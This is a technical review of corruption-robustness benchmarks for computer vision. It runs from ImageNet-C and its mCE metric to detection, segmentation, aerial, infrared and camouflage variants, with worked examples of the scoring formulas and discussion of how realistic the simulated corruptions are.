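# Corruption testing for object detection, segmentation and 3D scenes after ImageNet-C

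## ImageNet-C and the perception tasks it was carried to

Corruption testing measures how well a computer-vision system performs on degraded images. A researcher takes images already labeled with the right answers, uses a program to add noise, blur or artificial snow, and runs the system on the result. Each type of degradation is called a corruption. The system's score on the original images is its clean performance, and the drop from that score is a proxy for how much worse the system would do with a shaky camera or in a snowstorm.

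Researchers tested vision models on corrupted images before 2019, but each group chose its own corruptions and strengths, so results couldn't be compared and anyone could report the corruptions that suited them. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set a fixed list of corruptions and one scoring method. They called the test ImageNet-C, after ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare image classifiers. Others soon applied the method to systems that locate objects, label street scenes pixel by pixel or interpret laser scans.

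### The recipe

ImageNet-C is built from ImageNet's validation photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. A program applies fifteen corruptions to every photograph at five severity levels, producing 75 degraded copies of each. The copies keep the original label, so a frog under impulse noise still counts as a frog. A classifier trained only on other images then labels all the copies, and the tester averages its errors.

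| Group | The fifteen test corruptions | Extra corruption for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions have a physical counterpart. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture, is harder to match to a physical cause.

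The ImageNet-C programs work only on pixel values, so the set is called 2D common corruptions. The fog program, for example, uses the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw random cloud textures. It generates a different cloud for each photograph but uses no information about distance, so it treats a dog in the foreground and a hill on the horizon the same way.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the fifteen test corruptions, because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. Developers can tune on the four extra corruptions instead. Training on other distortions is allowed, but these include uniform noise, and it is debatable how novel the test's Gaussian noise is to a model trained on that.

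As early as 2019, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* pointed out that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs but no occlusion, translation or rotation. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier is still right, averaged over images and corruptions, with corruptions weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. (Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is the worst case under small changes that an attacker tailors to the classifier.) But the benchmark leaves out these frequencies, so frosted-glass blur counts as much as motion blur in the final average, though motion blur is far more common.

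ImageNet-C remains in use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, uses it but leaves out severity level 5, because corruption that strong often hid the object completely.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog tends to hide an object more than extra brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E is the share of images a classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity level *s*, its corruption error is

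$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

Across the five severity levels, AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under brightness changes, two of the fifteen corruptions, according to the table in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, has corruption errors of 80 and 57 on the same two, or about 71% and 32% of images mislabelled. If the test held only these two corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE would be (80 + 57) / 2 = 68.5, compared with 76.7 over all fifteen.

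Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to improvements on corruptions that the 2012 network handled relatively well. If a new network classifies ten more images in every hundred correctly under brightness changes, its corruption error for brightness falls by about 18 points. The same improvement under Gaussian noise lowers its corruption error for that noise by only about 11 points.

A network can also get a low mCE simply by being better at recognising objects in any condition. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Under Gaussian noise, for example, ResNet-50's error rises by 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%, while AlexNet's rises by 45, from 43.5% to 88.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich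 concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

Researchers who adapted ImageNet-C to object detection stopped using AlexNet as a baseline but still measured both absolute performance under corruption and performance relative to clean images. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the plain average score over all corruptions and severity levels, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by clean performance.

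### Tasks whose answers have a place in the image

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, sky or car, so two cars parked bumper to bumper come out as a single patch of "car". Instance segmentation separates them by giving each object its own outline, or mask. Depth estimation produces a depth map, which records the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Driving systems often also need 3D boxes, which they compute from camera images, a LiDAR point cloud (the set of 3D points that a laser scanner measures around the vehicle) or both.

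A corrupted image can keep its original class label even if the corruption moves the object's pixels, but its boxes and masks remain correct only if the object stays where it was.

Six clean datasets supply most of the pictures and scans that later researchers corrupted:

- Pascal VOC holds ordinary photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 20 classes such as bus, person and potted plant; Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, describe its 2007 edition.
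- For COCO, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 pictures of everyday scenes and had workers outline 2.5 million objects in them, all countable things rather than sky or grass.
- Cityscapes consists of street views that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, with fine pixel labels on 5,000 images.
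- ADE20K, from Zhou (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, offers 25,000 everyday scenes with pixel labels for objects and often for their parts.
- KITTI pairs camera images with laser scans of about 120,000 points each, from a station wagon that Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, drove around Karlsruhe.
- *nuScenes* (2019) covers 1,000 driving scenes in Boston and Singapore with cameras, laser scanner and radar, and comes with 1.4 million 3D boxes.

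### Scoring boxes and masks

A predicted region usually matches the true one only partly, so these tasks need a measure of how well the two fit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and the total area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. If the box were 40 pixels off, the IoU would be 6,000 / 14,000, or about 0.43. The Pascal VOC rule requires an IoU above 0.5, so only the first box counts as detecting the car.

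For segmentation the same quantity comes from counting pixels. With TP for the pixels of a class that the system labels correctly, FP for pixels it wrongly gives to that class and FN for pixels of the class that it misses,

$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average of the IoU scores for each class, and Cityscapes uses 19 classes. The 2007 Pascal challenge had instead measured the share of each class's pixels that a system labelled correctly. Everingham and colleagues explained that this measure was dropped because a system that labels every pixel "car" gets a perfect score on cars. Cordts and colleagues acknowledged that IoU also has a weakness. They count pixels over the whole test set, so objects that fill a large part of the image dominate the score of their class. A truck beside the camera outweighs many trucks further down the road, and a corruption that makes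 a system miss only the distant ones may barely change the mIoU.

Detection needs a further step, because a detector can find more objects by guessing more often. Average precision (AP) therefore penalizes false detections. The tester ranks all detections of a class by confidence and works down the list, tracking recall (the share of true objects found so far) and precision (the share of detections so far that are correct). A second box on the same car counts as a false detection. In the 2007 Pascal version, AP is the mean precision at eleven recall levels from 0 to 1, using the highest precision the detector reaches at or above each level.

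For example, suppose a test set contains two cars, and a detector's three boxes, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. After the first box, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1; after the third, recall is 1 and precision is 2/3. Six of the eleven recall levels (0 to 0.5) get a precision of 1 and the other five get 2/3, so the average, AP, is about 0.85.

COCO's version of AP is stricter. Its evaluation code by default computes AP at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. The box that was 20 pixels off passes the four lowest thresholds and fails the other six. A corruption that smears a car's edges but leaves it findable can therefore lower a detector's AP considerably on COCO without changing it on Pascal VOC, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

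### Why driving took up the recipe

The early driving datasets left out bad weather. Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow for Cityscapes because they thought such conditions required special techniques and datasets. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI in daytime on five days in September and October 2011 and left night, fog and rain for later. *nuScenes*, which appeared in 2019, the same year as ImageNet-C, was the first driving dataset to combine several kinds of sensor with scenes recorded in rain and darkness.

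Even mild differences in light affect segmentation. When Cordts and colleagues trained a network on Cityscapes and split the test images by season, it scored 3.8 percentage points better on images from the end of the year, probably because cloudy autumn skies give softer light. That was a good reason to test in worse conditions, but bad weather is unpredictable and labelling is slow. Annotating and checking one finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, even in clear conditions. In dense fog, an annotator has to guess where a pedestrian's coat ends. Researchers can't reuse the old labels by driving down the same street again in bad weather, because the people and cars will have moved.

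A program avoids all of this by adding the fog after annotators have outlined the objects in clear-weather images. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images, and fifteen corruptions at five severity levels turn them into 37,500 labelled test images. Labelling that many by hand at the original pace would take more than 56,000 hours. That figure somewhat overstates the time saved, since nobody would label 75 versions of one scene separately, but it shows why the method is appealing.

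In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues extended ImageNet-C's method to object detection and driving. Besides citing cost, they argued that nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet on the road. So they proposed testing on a wide range of corruptions absent from the training data, and presented the result as a "useful approximation" for predicting performance in rain, snow, fog and darkness.

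### Two readings of a corruption score

That optimistic reading goes back to ImageNet-C itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that better performance on their benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are numerous and diverse. On this view, a detector that copes with fifteen unfamiliar corruptions has learned something about objects that will also help it with a sixteenth, such as sleet.

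On the narrower reading, the score measures resistance to fifteen particular programs. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use blur to argue this in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Real defocus depends on the lens aperture and the distance to objects, and real motion blur depends on what moves while the shutter is open. A detector that withstands the benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under either, even when the pictures look alike to a person. Hendrycks and Dietterich concede part of this in their rule against training on the corruptions, which presumes that a model can learn the effects without becoming robust in general.

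If corruption scores predict performance in real use, then when two detectors perform equally well on clean images, the one with the better corruption score should also do better on photographs taken in real fog. Training methods that raise the score should also raise performance in real fog. If the scores reflect only robustness to the particular effects the benchmark generates, these gains should shrink as real conditions look less like those effects. The answer may well differ between corruptions, because a benchmark can apply the same JPEG compression a camera does, but a cloud texture laid over a street scene at best resembles fog.

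## The corrupted detection datasets Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

In 2019 Michaelis and colleagues released three corrupted test sets for object detectors, Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, which make up their Robust Detection Benchmark. They made each set by applying the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severity levels, to images from an existing detection dataset, and kept the original bounding boxes as the correct answers.

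### Corrupting pictures of any size

Michaelis and colleagues made Pascal-C by corrupting the 2007 test images of Pascal VOC, and COCO-C and Cityscapes-C by corrupting the validation images of COCO and Cityscapes. They applied fifteen corruptions at five levels each, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. COCO's 2017 validation set has 5,000 images, so COCO-C has 375,000, ten times as many as Cityscapes-C.

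The ImageNet-C code couldn't corrupt these datasets without changes. It had separate functions for a few fixed image sizes, many of its corruptions worked only on square images, and it required colour images. COCO images come in many shapes, and 2 to 3% of the images in Pascal VOC and COCO are greyscale. So Michaelis's group rewrote the functions and published them as a Python package, imagecorruptions, which works on images of any size.

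The rewriting changed some of the effects themselves. The frost corruption lays pieces of frost photographs over the image. If the image is larger than the frost photograph, the package enlarges the photograph to fit, which makes the crystals coarser. Motion blur and snow originally relied on ImageMagick, a separate image-editing program, which the package replaces with new Python code. A corruption in COCO-C therefore has the same name and purpose as its original in ImageNet-C but may not match it pixel for pixel.

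The rule against training on the fifteen test corruptions carried over too, as did the four extra corruptions for tuning.

The name COCO-C has since become ambiguous, so two papers that report a score on COCO-C may have run quite different tests. Becker and colleagues list several datasets with that name or a similar one. One applies a single corruption at a single level to each image, so the test stays at 5,000 images. Another replaces the ImageNet-C effects with simulated camera damage, such as a broken focus motor or a memory fault.

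### mPC and rPC

Michaelis and colleagues score a detector with whatever measure its dataset normally uses. For Pascal-C this is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and for the other two it is the stricter COCO version. If $P_{c,s}$ is the score under corruption *c* at severity level *s*, then

$$mPC = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} P_{c,s}, \qquad rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{clean}}$$

where the sums run over all fifteen corruptions and five levels.

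The main example is Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into more abstract features, is ResNet-50. On Pascal VOC, this detector scores 80.5 on clean images and 48.6 on average under corruption, so its rPC is 48.6 / 80.5, or 60.4%. On COCO its score drops from 36.3 to 18.2, about half the clean score, and on Cityscapes it drops from 36.4 to 12.2, about a third.

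Michaelis's group attribute the differences to the images, which are rather simple in Pascal and contain many small objects in Cityscapes. Comparing COCO with Cityscapes is reasonably fair, because both use the same score and their clean results are almost equal. However, some of the gap between 60% and 50% probably comes from Pascal's more lenient scoring.

Because mPC doesn't use AlexNet as a baseline, ten extra points of AP under brightness changes raise it by 10 / 15, or about 0.67, just as ten extra points under Gaussian noise do. This makes mPC easier to interpret, but corruptions that barely affect a detector count as much as those under which it detects almost nothing.

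A high rPC can also come from a poor clean score. Training Faster R-CNN only on COCO images repainted in the styles of artworks raised rPC from 50.2% to 65.6% even though mPC fell from 18.2 to 14.1, because clean AP dropped to 21.5. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC and requires entrants to report clean AP, mPC and rPC.

The amount a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. On Pascal-C, the corruptions that changed pixel values most tended, if anything, to leave the detector with a slightly higher rPC (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness alter the whole image but preserve its local structure, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels but sharply lowers the detector's score. Structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, was a slightly better guide, but its correlation with rPC was only 0.48.

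### Better backbones and better heads

Michaelis and colleagues also varied the detector's two main parts, the backbone and the head. They replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with stronger ones, either the deeper ResNet-101 or ResNeXt-101, which splits its layers into 32 or 64 parallel branches. Separately, they kept ResNet-50 and changed the head, which turns features into boxes and classes. The alternatives were Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several rounds; Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object; and RetinaNet, which skips region proposals.

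| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32 branches | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64 branches | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
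| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |

From the weakest backbone to the strongest, clean AP rises by 5.0 points and mPC by 5.2. The detector loses about 18 points to corruption whichever backbone it has. (The pattern holds for the individual corruptions as well, except the blurs.) With a fixed loss *L*, rPC is

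$$rPC = \frac{P_{clean} - L}{P_{clean}} = 1 - \frac{L}{P_{clean}}$$

so it has to go up whenever the clean score does. With *L* at 18, raising clean AP from 36.3 to 41.3 takes rPC from 50.4% to 56.4%, almost exactly the rise in the table. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that the stronger backbone loses fewer points to noise or fog.

Gains from better heads, by contrast, shrink under corruption. Cascade R-CNN beats Faster R-CNN by 4.1 points on clean images but by only 1.9 under corruption, so rPC stays near 50%. The group's explanation is that a head depends on the features it receives, so a better head can extract little more once corruption has damaged them.

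The detector's loss under corruption stayed at 18 points with these backbones. This counts as greater robustness if we expect corruption to remove a fixed share of performance, but not if we expect it to remove a fixed number of points.

Faster R-CNN with the largest ResNeXt and Cascade Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 score almost the same on clean COCO images, 41.3 and 41.2, but under corruption they score 23.4 and 20.7. In this case, the corrupted images add information that the clean score lacks. The group's checks on the driving set BDD100K and on Foggy Cityscapes don't show whether the first detector also does better in real fog, because they compare ways of training one detector, not this pair.

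Results with deformable convolutions, filters in the backbone that adapt the positions they sample to the image, support the explanation based on features. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and these filters scores 40.0 on clean images and 22.4 under corruption. Cascade R-CNN scores slightly higher on clean images, at 40.4, but only 20.1 under corruption.

Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the study, combined a large ResNeXt backbone, a more elaborate head and extra training data. It scored 50.6 on clean images and 32.7 under corruption. Its rPC of 64.7% was easily the highest among the standard detectors, but it lost 17.9 points, the same as Faster R-CNN with the largest ResNeXt.

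Results for instance segmentation were much the same. Under corruption, Mask R-CNN kept 49.1% of its clean segmentation score on COCO and 30.5% on Cityscapes. In box detection on Cityscapes, it scored higher than Faster R-CNN on clean images (37.5 to 36.4) but slightly lower on corrupted ones (11.7 to 12.2).

### Sixty-one detectors and a worst-case score

Michaelis's group tested about a dozen combinations of detector and backbone, nearly all with convolutional backbones from the ResNet family. DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), covers 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to recent systems such as Co-DETR. These newer systems find objects with attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of the image.

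DetecBench's headline score is a minimum. The generalization ability measure, or GAM, is the lowest AP a detector gets under any corruption at a given severity level:

$$GAM_s = \min_c P_{c,s}$$

The published comparison uses only severity level 3. Suppose a detector scores 30 under each of 22 corruptions and 2 under a 23rd. Its average is 28.8 and its GAM is 2. GAM is a sensible measure for a safety engineer, since an average can hide a condition in which the detector finds almost nothing. But GAM depends heavily on which corruptions are in the list, and a single badly calibrated one can determine it.

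DetecBench's list has 23 entries: the fifteen 2D common corruptions and eight from 3D Common Corruptions, a later set that uses scene depth. The detectors do reasonably well under most of them, though clearly worse than on clean images. They fail almost completely under three of the depth-based effects, two kinds of motion blur and a fog. All 61 detectors therefore have a very low GAM, so the score is a poor measure of how they handle the original fifteen corruptions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* defends including the three effects, arguing that they are very realistic, and reports that its findings also hold for averages.

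The backbone again makes a large difference. DetecBench compares convolutional backbones, which build up an image description from small local filters, with transformers, which use attention. Transformers do only slightly better on clean images, but they are clearly ahead under corruption, where only one convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, comes close. The detectors DINO and DDQ-DETR do relatively well under corruption with Swin-L, a large transformer, but very poorly with ResNet-50. Detectors with attention-based heads have the best clean scores, but without a large Swin backbone they are no more robust than older designs. This fits what Michaelis's group had found about heads.

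It is less certain that attention itself explains the results. Swin-L is far larger than ResNet-50 and also newer, and ConvNeXt-B does well without attention. Size alone isn't the explanation either, since parameter count correlates only moderately with robustness. A fairer test would compare backbones of similar size and age in the same detector. DetecBench includes five detectors, among them Cascade R-CNN and TOOD, with both a small Swin and a small ConvNeXt, but its stated conclusion is based on the two families as a whole.

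*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* finds a strong positive correlation between detectors' clean AP and their scores under corruption, but clean AP has risen faster than robustness over the years. The two findings are compatible because correlated measures can rise at different rates. The robustness score is also a minimum that is close to zero for almost every detector, so it can show little progress.

The 2019 results look better because most or all of the improvement on clean images, depending on the comparison, remained under the fifteen original corruptions. Hybrid Task Cascade beat Faster R-CNN with a ResNeXt backbone of the same size by 9.3 points, both on clean images and under corruption. Adding deformable convolutions raised that Faster R-CNN to 43.4 on clean images and 26.7 under corruption, which cut the lead to 7.2 and 6.0 points.

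### Aerial, infrared and camouflaged targets

COCO and Cityscapes resemble ImageNet in that they contain ordinary colour photographs taken from near the ground. Other researchers applied the same method to less similar images. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applies it to DOTA, a collection of overhead views in which detectors must find ships, vehicles and sports fields at any angle. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) corrupts two sets of infrared images, LLVIP from surveillance cameras and FLIR from a camera on the front of a car. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) uses pictures of animals and other objects that blend into their background, where the task is to mark the object's pixels.

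| Dataset | Kept from ImageNet-C | Dropped, changed or added | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-C | All fifteen test corruptions | The four tuning corruptions become test corruptions; clouds get a separate test, DOTA-Cloudy | 1 to 5 |
| LLVIP-C and FLIR-C | Fourteen test corruptions | Frosted-glass blur dropped | 5 for LLVIP-C, 2 for FLIR-C |
| COD10K-C | Gaussian noise, motion blur, Gaussian blur, contrast, fog, JPEG compression, all with new settings | Darkening replaces brightening; rain added; other noises and blurs, snow, frost, elastic transformation and pixelation dropped | 1 to 5, newly defined |

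Few of these choices about which corruptions to include were based on physical realism. Medeiros et al. dropped frosted-glass blur because they had no fast implementation of it, not because it never occurs in infrared images. He et al. kept every corruption, which gives 95 corrupted versions of each of DOTA's 937 test images, or 89,015 in all, but leaves developers no separate corruptions to tune on.

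Noise and blur carry over best to other kinds of cameras. He and colleagues point out that an aerial camera's sensor is noisy in poor light or when it gets warm, and that the camera can be out of focus or move too fast. Much the same applies to wildlife cameras, and infrared cameras also have noisy sensors and imperfect focus. Zoom blur is harder to justify outside driving, because a car's camera moves towards its subjects but satellites and wall-mounted surveillance cameras do not.

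Motion blur also raises a problem specific to camouflage, because COD10K-C blurs the whole image sideways, as a shaking camera might. If an animal moved in front of a still camera, it would blur while the leaves behind it stayed sharp, and that difference might reveal the animal.

#### Weather from above and in infrared

The weather corruptions suit these images much less well. ImageNet-C's snow imitates flakes in front of a camera near the ground, and its frost imitates ice on a pane of glass. From high above, snow mostly appears as a white landscape. He and colleagues include fog, snow, frost and spatter among their corruptions, but they describe physical causes only for noise and blur. They consider clouds between the camera and the ground the most important obstacle, and ground-level photographs rarely contain this obstacle.

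DOTA-Cloudy adds clouds from real satellite images to clean DOTA images. The researchers cut 30 cloudy patches of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from ten Landsat 8 scenes. In each patch they subtracted a brightness threshold, which reduced the darker ground to zero and left only the clouds, then scaled the clouds up to restore their lost brightness. They laid the clouds over a DOTA image, dimming the ground beneath and adding the cloud's own light. They couldn't easily grade the result into severity levels, so each detector gets a single cloud score, which they divide by its clean score.

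These clouds have realistic shapes but are at the wrong scale for DOTA images. Landsat 8 records its colour bands at 30 metres per pixel, so a 1,024-pixel patch is about 30 kilometres wide. DOTA's labels include small vehicles, which would be invisible at that scale. A cloud bank many kilometres wide therefore looks only as big as a harbour or a car park when it is laid over a DOTA image. The test is still closer than the frost corruption to the conditions an aerial detector faces.

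He et al. ran eleven detectors on the two tests. Detectors with stronger backbones were more robust, which extends the backbone result from COCO to overhead views. Detectors whose features stay stable when an object is rotated were also more robust.

ImageNet-C's weather effects are a problem in infrared because brightness has a different meaning there. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, and warm things usually appear bright. The white flakes added by ImageNet-C's snow corruption would therefore represent snow as warm as the pedestrians. The brightness corruption suggests stronger light in a photograph, but it can't mean that in a thermal image because the camera doesn't depend on light.

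The LLVIP-C results show how much this can matter. Medeiros and colleagues compared a Faster R-CNN trained only on COCO's colour photographs with a copy they trained further on infrared images. Scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with corruptions at level 5.

| LLVIP test images | Trained on colour photographs only | Trained further on infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2 | 93.7 |
| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 |
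| Pixelation | 4.0 | 87.7 |
| Zoom blur | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| Brightness | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| Contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all fourteen | 41.0 | 56.4 |

Further training helped greatly with blur and pixelation but hurt performance on corruptions that change brightness across much of the image. A plausible reason is that the detector had learned to look for bright bodies against a dark street, a cue that snow, fog, brightness and contrast corruptions all disturb. Without zoom blur and snow, which are not very realistic here, the infrared-trained detector would average 63.8 instead of 56.4.

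The zero under contrast has a different explanation. Infrared images have less contrast than photographs to begin with, and a setting chosen for photographs can remove what little there is. On FLIR-C, the equivalent detector still scores 75.5 at level 2, against 77.6 on clean images. Medeiros's group chose that lower level because the FLIR images were already compressed and level 5 ruined them. Low contrast is still a real problem in infrared, for instance when a street is nearly as warm as the people on it.

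Their remedy, WiSE-OD, averages the weights of the two detectors. On LLVIP this raised the clean score to 96.1 and mPC to 75.1 without training on corruptions, although the score under contrast corruption remained low at 10.6. The group acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out faults specific to infrared cameras, such as thermal blooming, fogged lenses and the coarse steps in which some sensors record temperature.

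Both infrared tests compute "mPC" at a single severity level, while DOTA-C averages it over five levels and nineteen corruptions. The scores are therefore not comparable with each other or with COCO-C scores, despite the shared name.

#### Camouflage and the effect of the list

COD10K-C has 2,026 test images and applies eight corruptions at five levels, for a total of 81,040 corrupted images. Sayem scores the marked regions with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. Dice gives higher scores than IoU when regions partly overlap. For example, two regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 have a Dice score of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.67.

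Here the choice of corruptions shapes the result in a way that is easy to trace. ImageNet-C's fog at least has a cloud texture. COD10K-C's fog blends every pixel with white by the same proportion, from 12% at level 1 to 44% at level 5. If α is that proportion, a pixel with value *x* becomes

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + 255\,\alpha$$

and the difference between any two pixels shrinks by the factor 1 − α, at most to 56% of what it was. In other words, this fog is a reduction in contrast plus some extra brightness. The benchmark's own contrast corruption is stronger, with factors down to 0.30.

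SINet-v2, the best of the tested models on clean images, scores 0.734 on them, 0.730 in fog, 0.729 with reduced contrast and 0.731 in the dark. Its score falls to 0.549 under motion blur and 0.566 under Gaussian noise. Camouflaged objects differ from their background mainly in fine texture and faint edges, which blur and noise destroy but a uniform change in brightness preserves.

Over all eight corruptions, SINet-v2 keeps 88% of its clean score. Without fog, contrast and darkening, it keeps 81%. Real fog hides distant animals more than near ones, so the small drop under simulated fog is weak evidence of how the model would perform in real fog.

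Sayem also proposes a smaller model, RobustCODLite, which keeps 92.3% of its clean score under corruption, more than any other model in the comparison. But its training included the same eight types of corruption, at levels 1 to 4, a practice Hendrycks and Dietterich had warned against. When trained without corrupted images, it keeps 86.5%, slightly less than SINet-v2, whose public version Sayem tested without retraining. Even when trained with them, RobustCODLite has a lower average score under corruption than SINet-v2, 0.632 to 0.644.

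## Corrupted segmentation datasets and more realistic blur and noise

Most researchers who corrupted detection datasets used ImageNet-C's effects largely unchanged. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, applied the same effects to segmentation but found their "level of realism" to be "rather lacking". They added three effects modelled on how a camera's sensor and lens affect a picture. They tested the same networks on the same street scenes with both ImageNet-C's blur and noise and the versions meant to be realistic.

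### Nineteen corruptions on three datasets

The test images come from the validation sets of Cityscapes (500 images), Pascal VOC 2012 (1,449) and ADE20K (2,000). Kamann and Rother applied nineteen corruptions, most of them at five severity levels, and so tested each network on almost 400,000 corrupted images. Sixteen of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C. These include all four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reserved for tuning, but not zoom blur, elastic transformation or pixelation.

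Most of the experiments use DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network whose parts can be swapped. Its backbone extracts features, a second module compares them at several scales, and a decoder uses the result to assign a class to every pixel. The study covers six backbones: the small MobileNet-V2, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, and three sizes of Xception, a newer design. It also covers six other networks, including PSPNet, the lightweight ICNet, and GSCNN, which processes object shapes in a separate branch. All the networks were trained only on clean images.

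To score the networks, Kamann and Rother adapted ImageNet-C's corruption error. They replaced the share of misclassified images with the degradation *D* = 1 − mIoU, and AlexNet, which can't segment, with a reference network. For a network *f* under corruption *c* at severity level *s*, corruption degradation (CD) and relative corruption degradation (rCD) are

$$CD_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s} D_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s} D_{s,c}^{ref}}, \qquad rCD_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s} \left(D_{s,c}^f - D_{clean}^f\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(D_{s,c}^{ref} - D_{clean}^{ref}\right)}$$

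Values below 100% mean the network does better than the reference, which is MobileNet-V2 for the DeepLabv3+ backbones and ICNet for the other networks. The sums normally run over five levels, but noise hurt the networks so badly that Kamann and Rother counted only its first three. The networks' average scores for noise would be even lower if all five were counted.

The Cityscapes fog results show how CD and rCD work. ICNet scores 27.3 mIoU in fog and GSCNN scores 67.9, so GSCNN's CD is (100 − 67.9) / (100 − 27.3), or 44%. On clean images, ICNet scores 65.9 and GSCNN scores 80.9. Fog lowers GSCNN's score by 13.0 points and ICNet's by 38.6, so GSCNN's rCD is 13.0 / 38.6, or 34%.

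Both ratios can mislead at the extremes. ICNet loses only 0.7 points under the new lens blur, so DilatedNet, which loses 7.5, gets an rCD of more than 1,100%. Kamann and Rother left lens blur out of their averages for this reason. Under Gaussian noise, CD makes large differences look small. MobileNet-V2 scores just 6.4, so even a network that labelled every pixel wrongly would have a CD of only 107%. Xception-71 scores more than twice as high as MobileNet-V2, yet its CD is 91%. Plain mIoU scores are easier to interpret in both cases.

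### Noise, blur and distortion from a real camera

ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise adds random values with the same spread to every pixel. In real photographs, dark areas are noisier than bright ones. Kamann and Rother imitate this with the formula

$$I_{noise,c} = \log_2\left(2^{\Phi_c} + w_s\,(N_{lum} + N_{chrom,c})\right)$$

where Φ<sub>c</sub> is the pixel's original brightness in colour channel *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1. N<sub>lum</sub> is a random number that all three colour channels share, which produces grey grain. N<sub>chrom,c</sub> is a separate random number for each channel, which produces coloured specks. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weight w<sub>s</sub> depends on the severity level.

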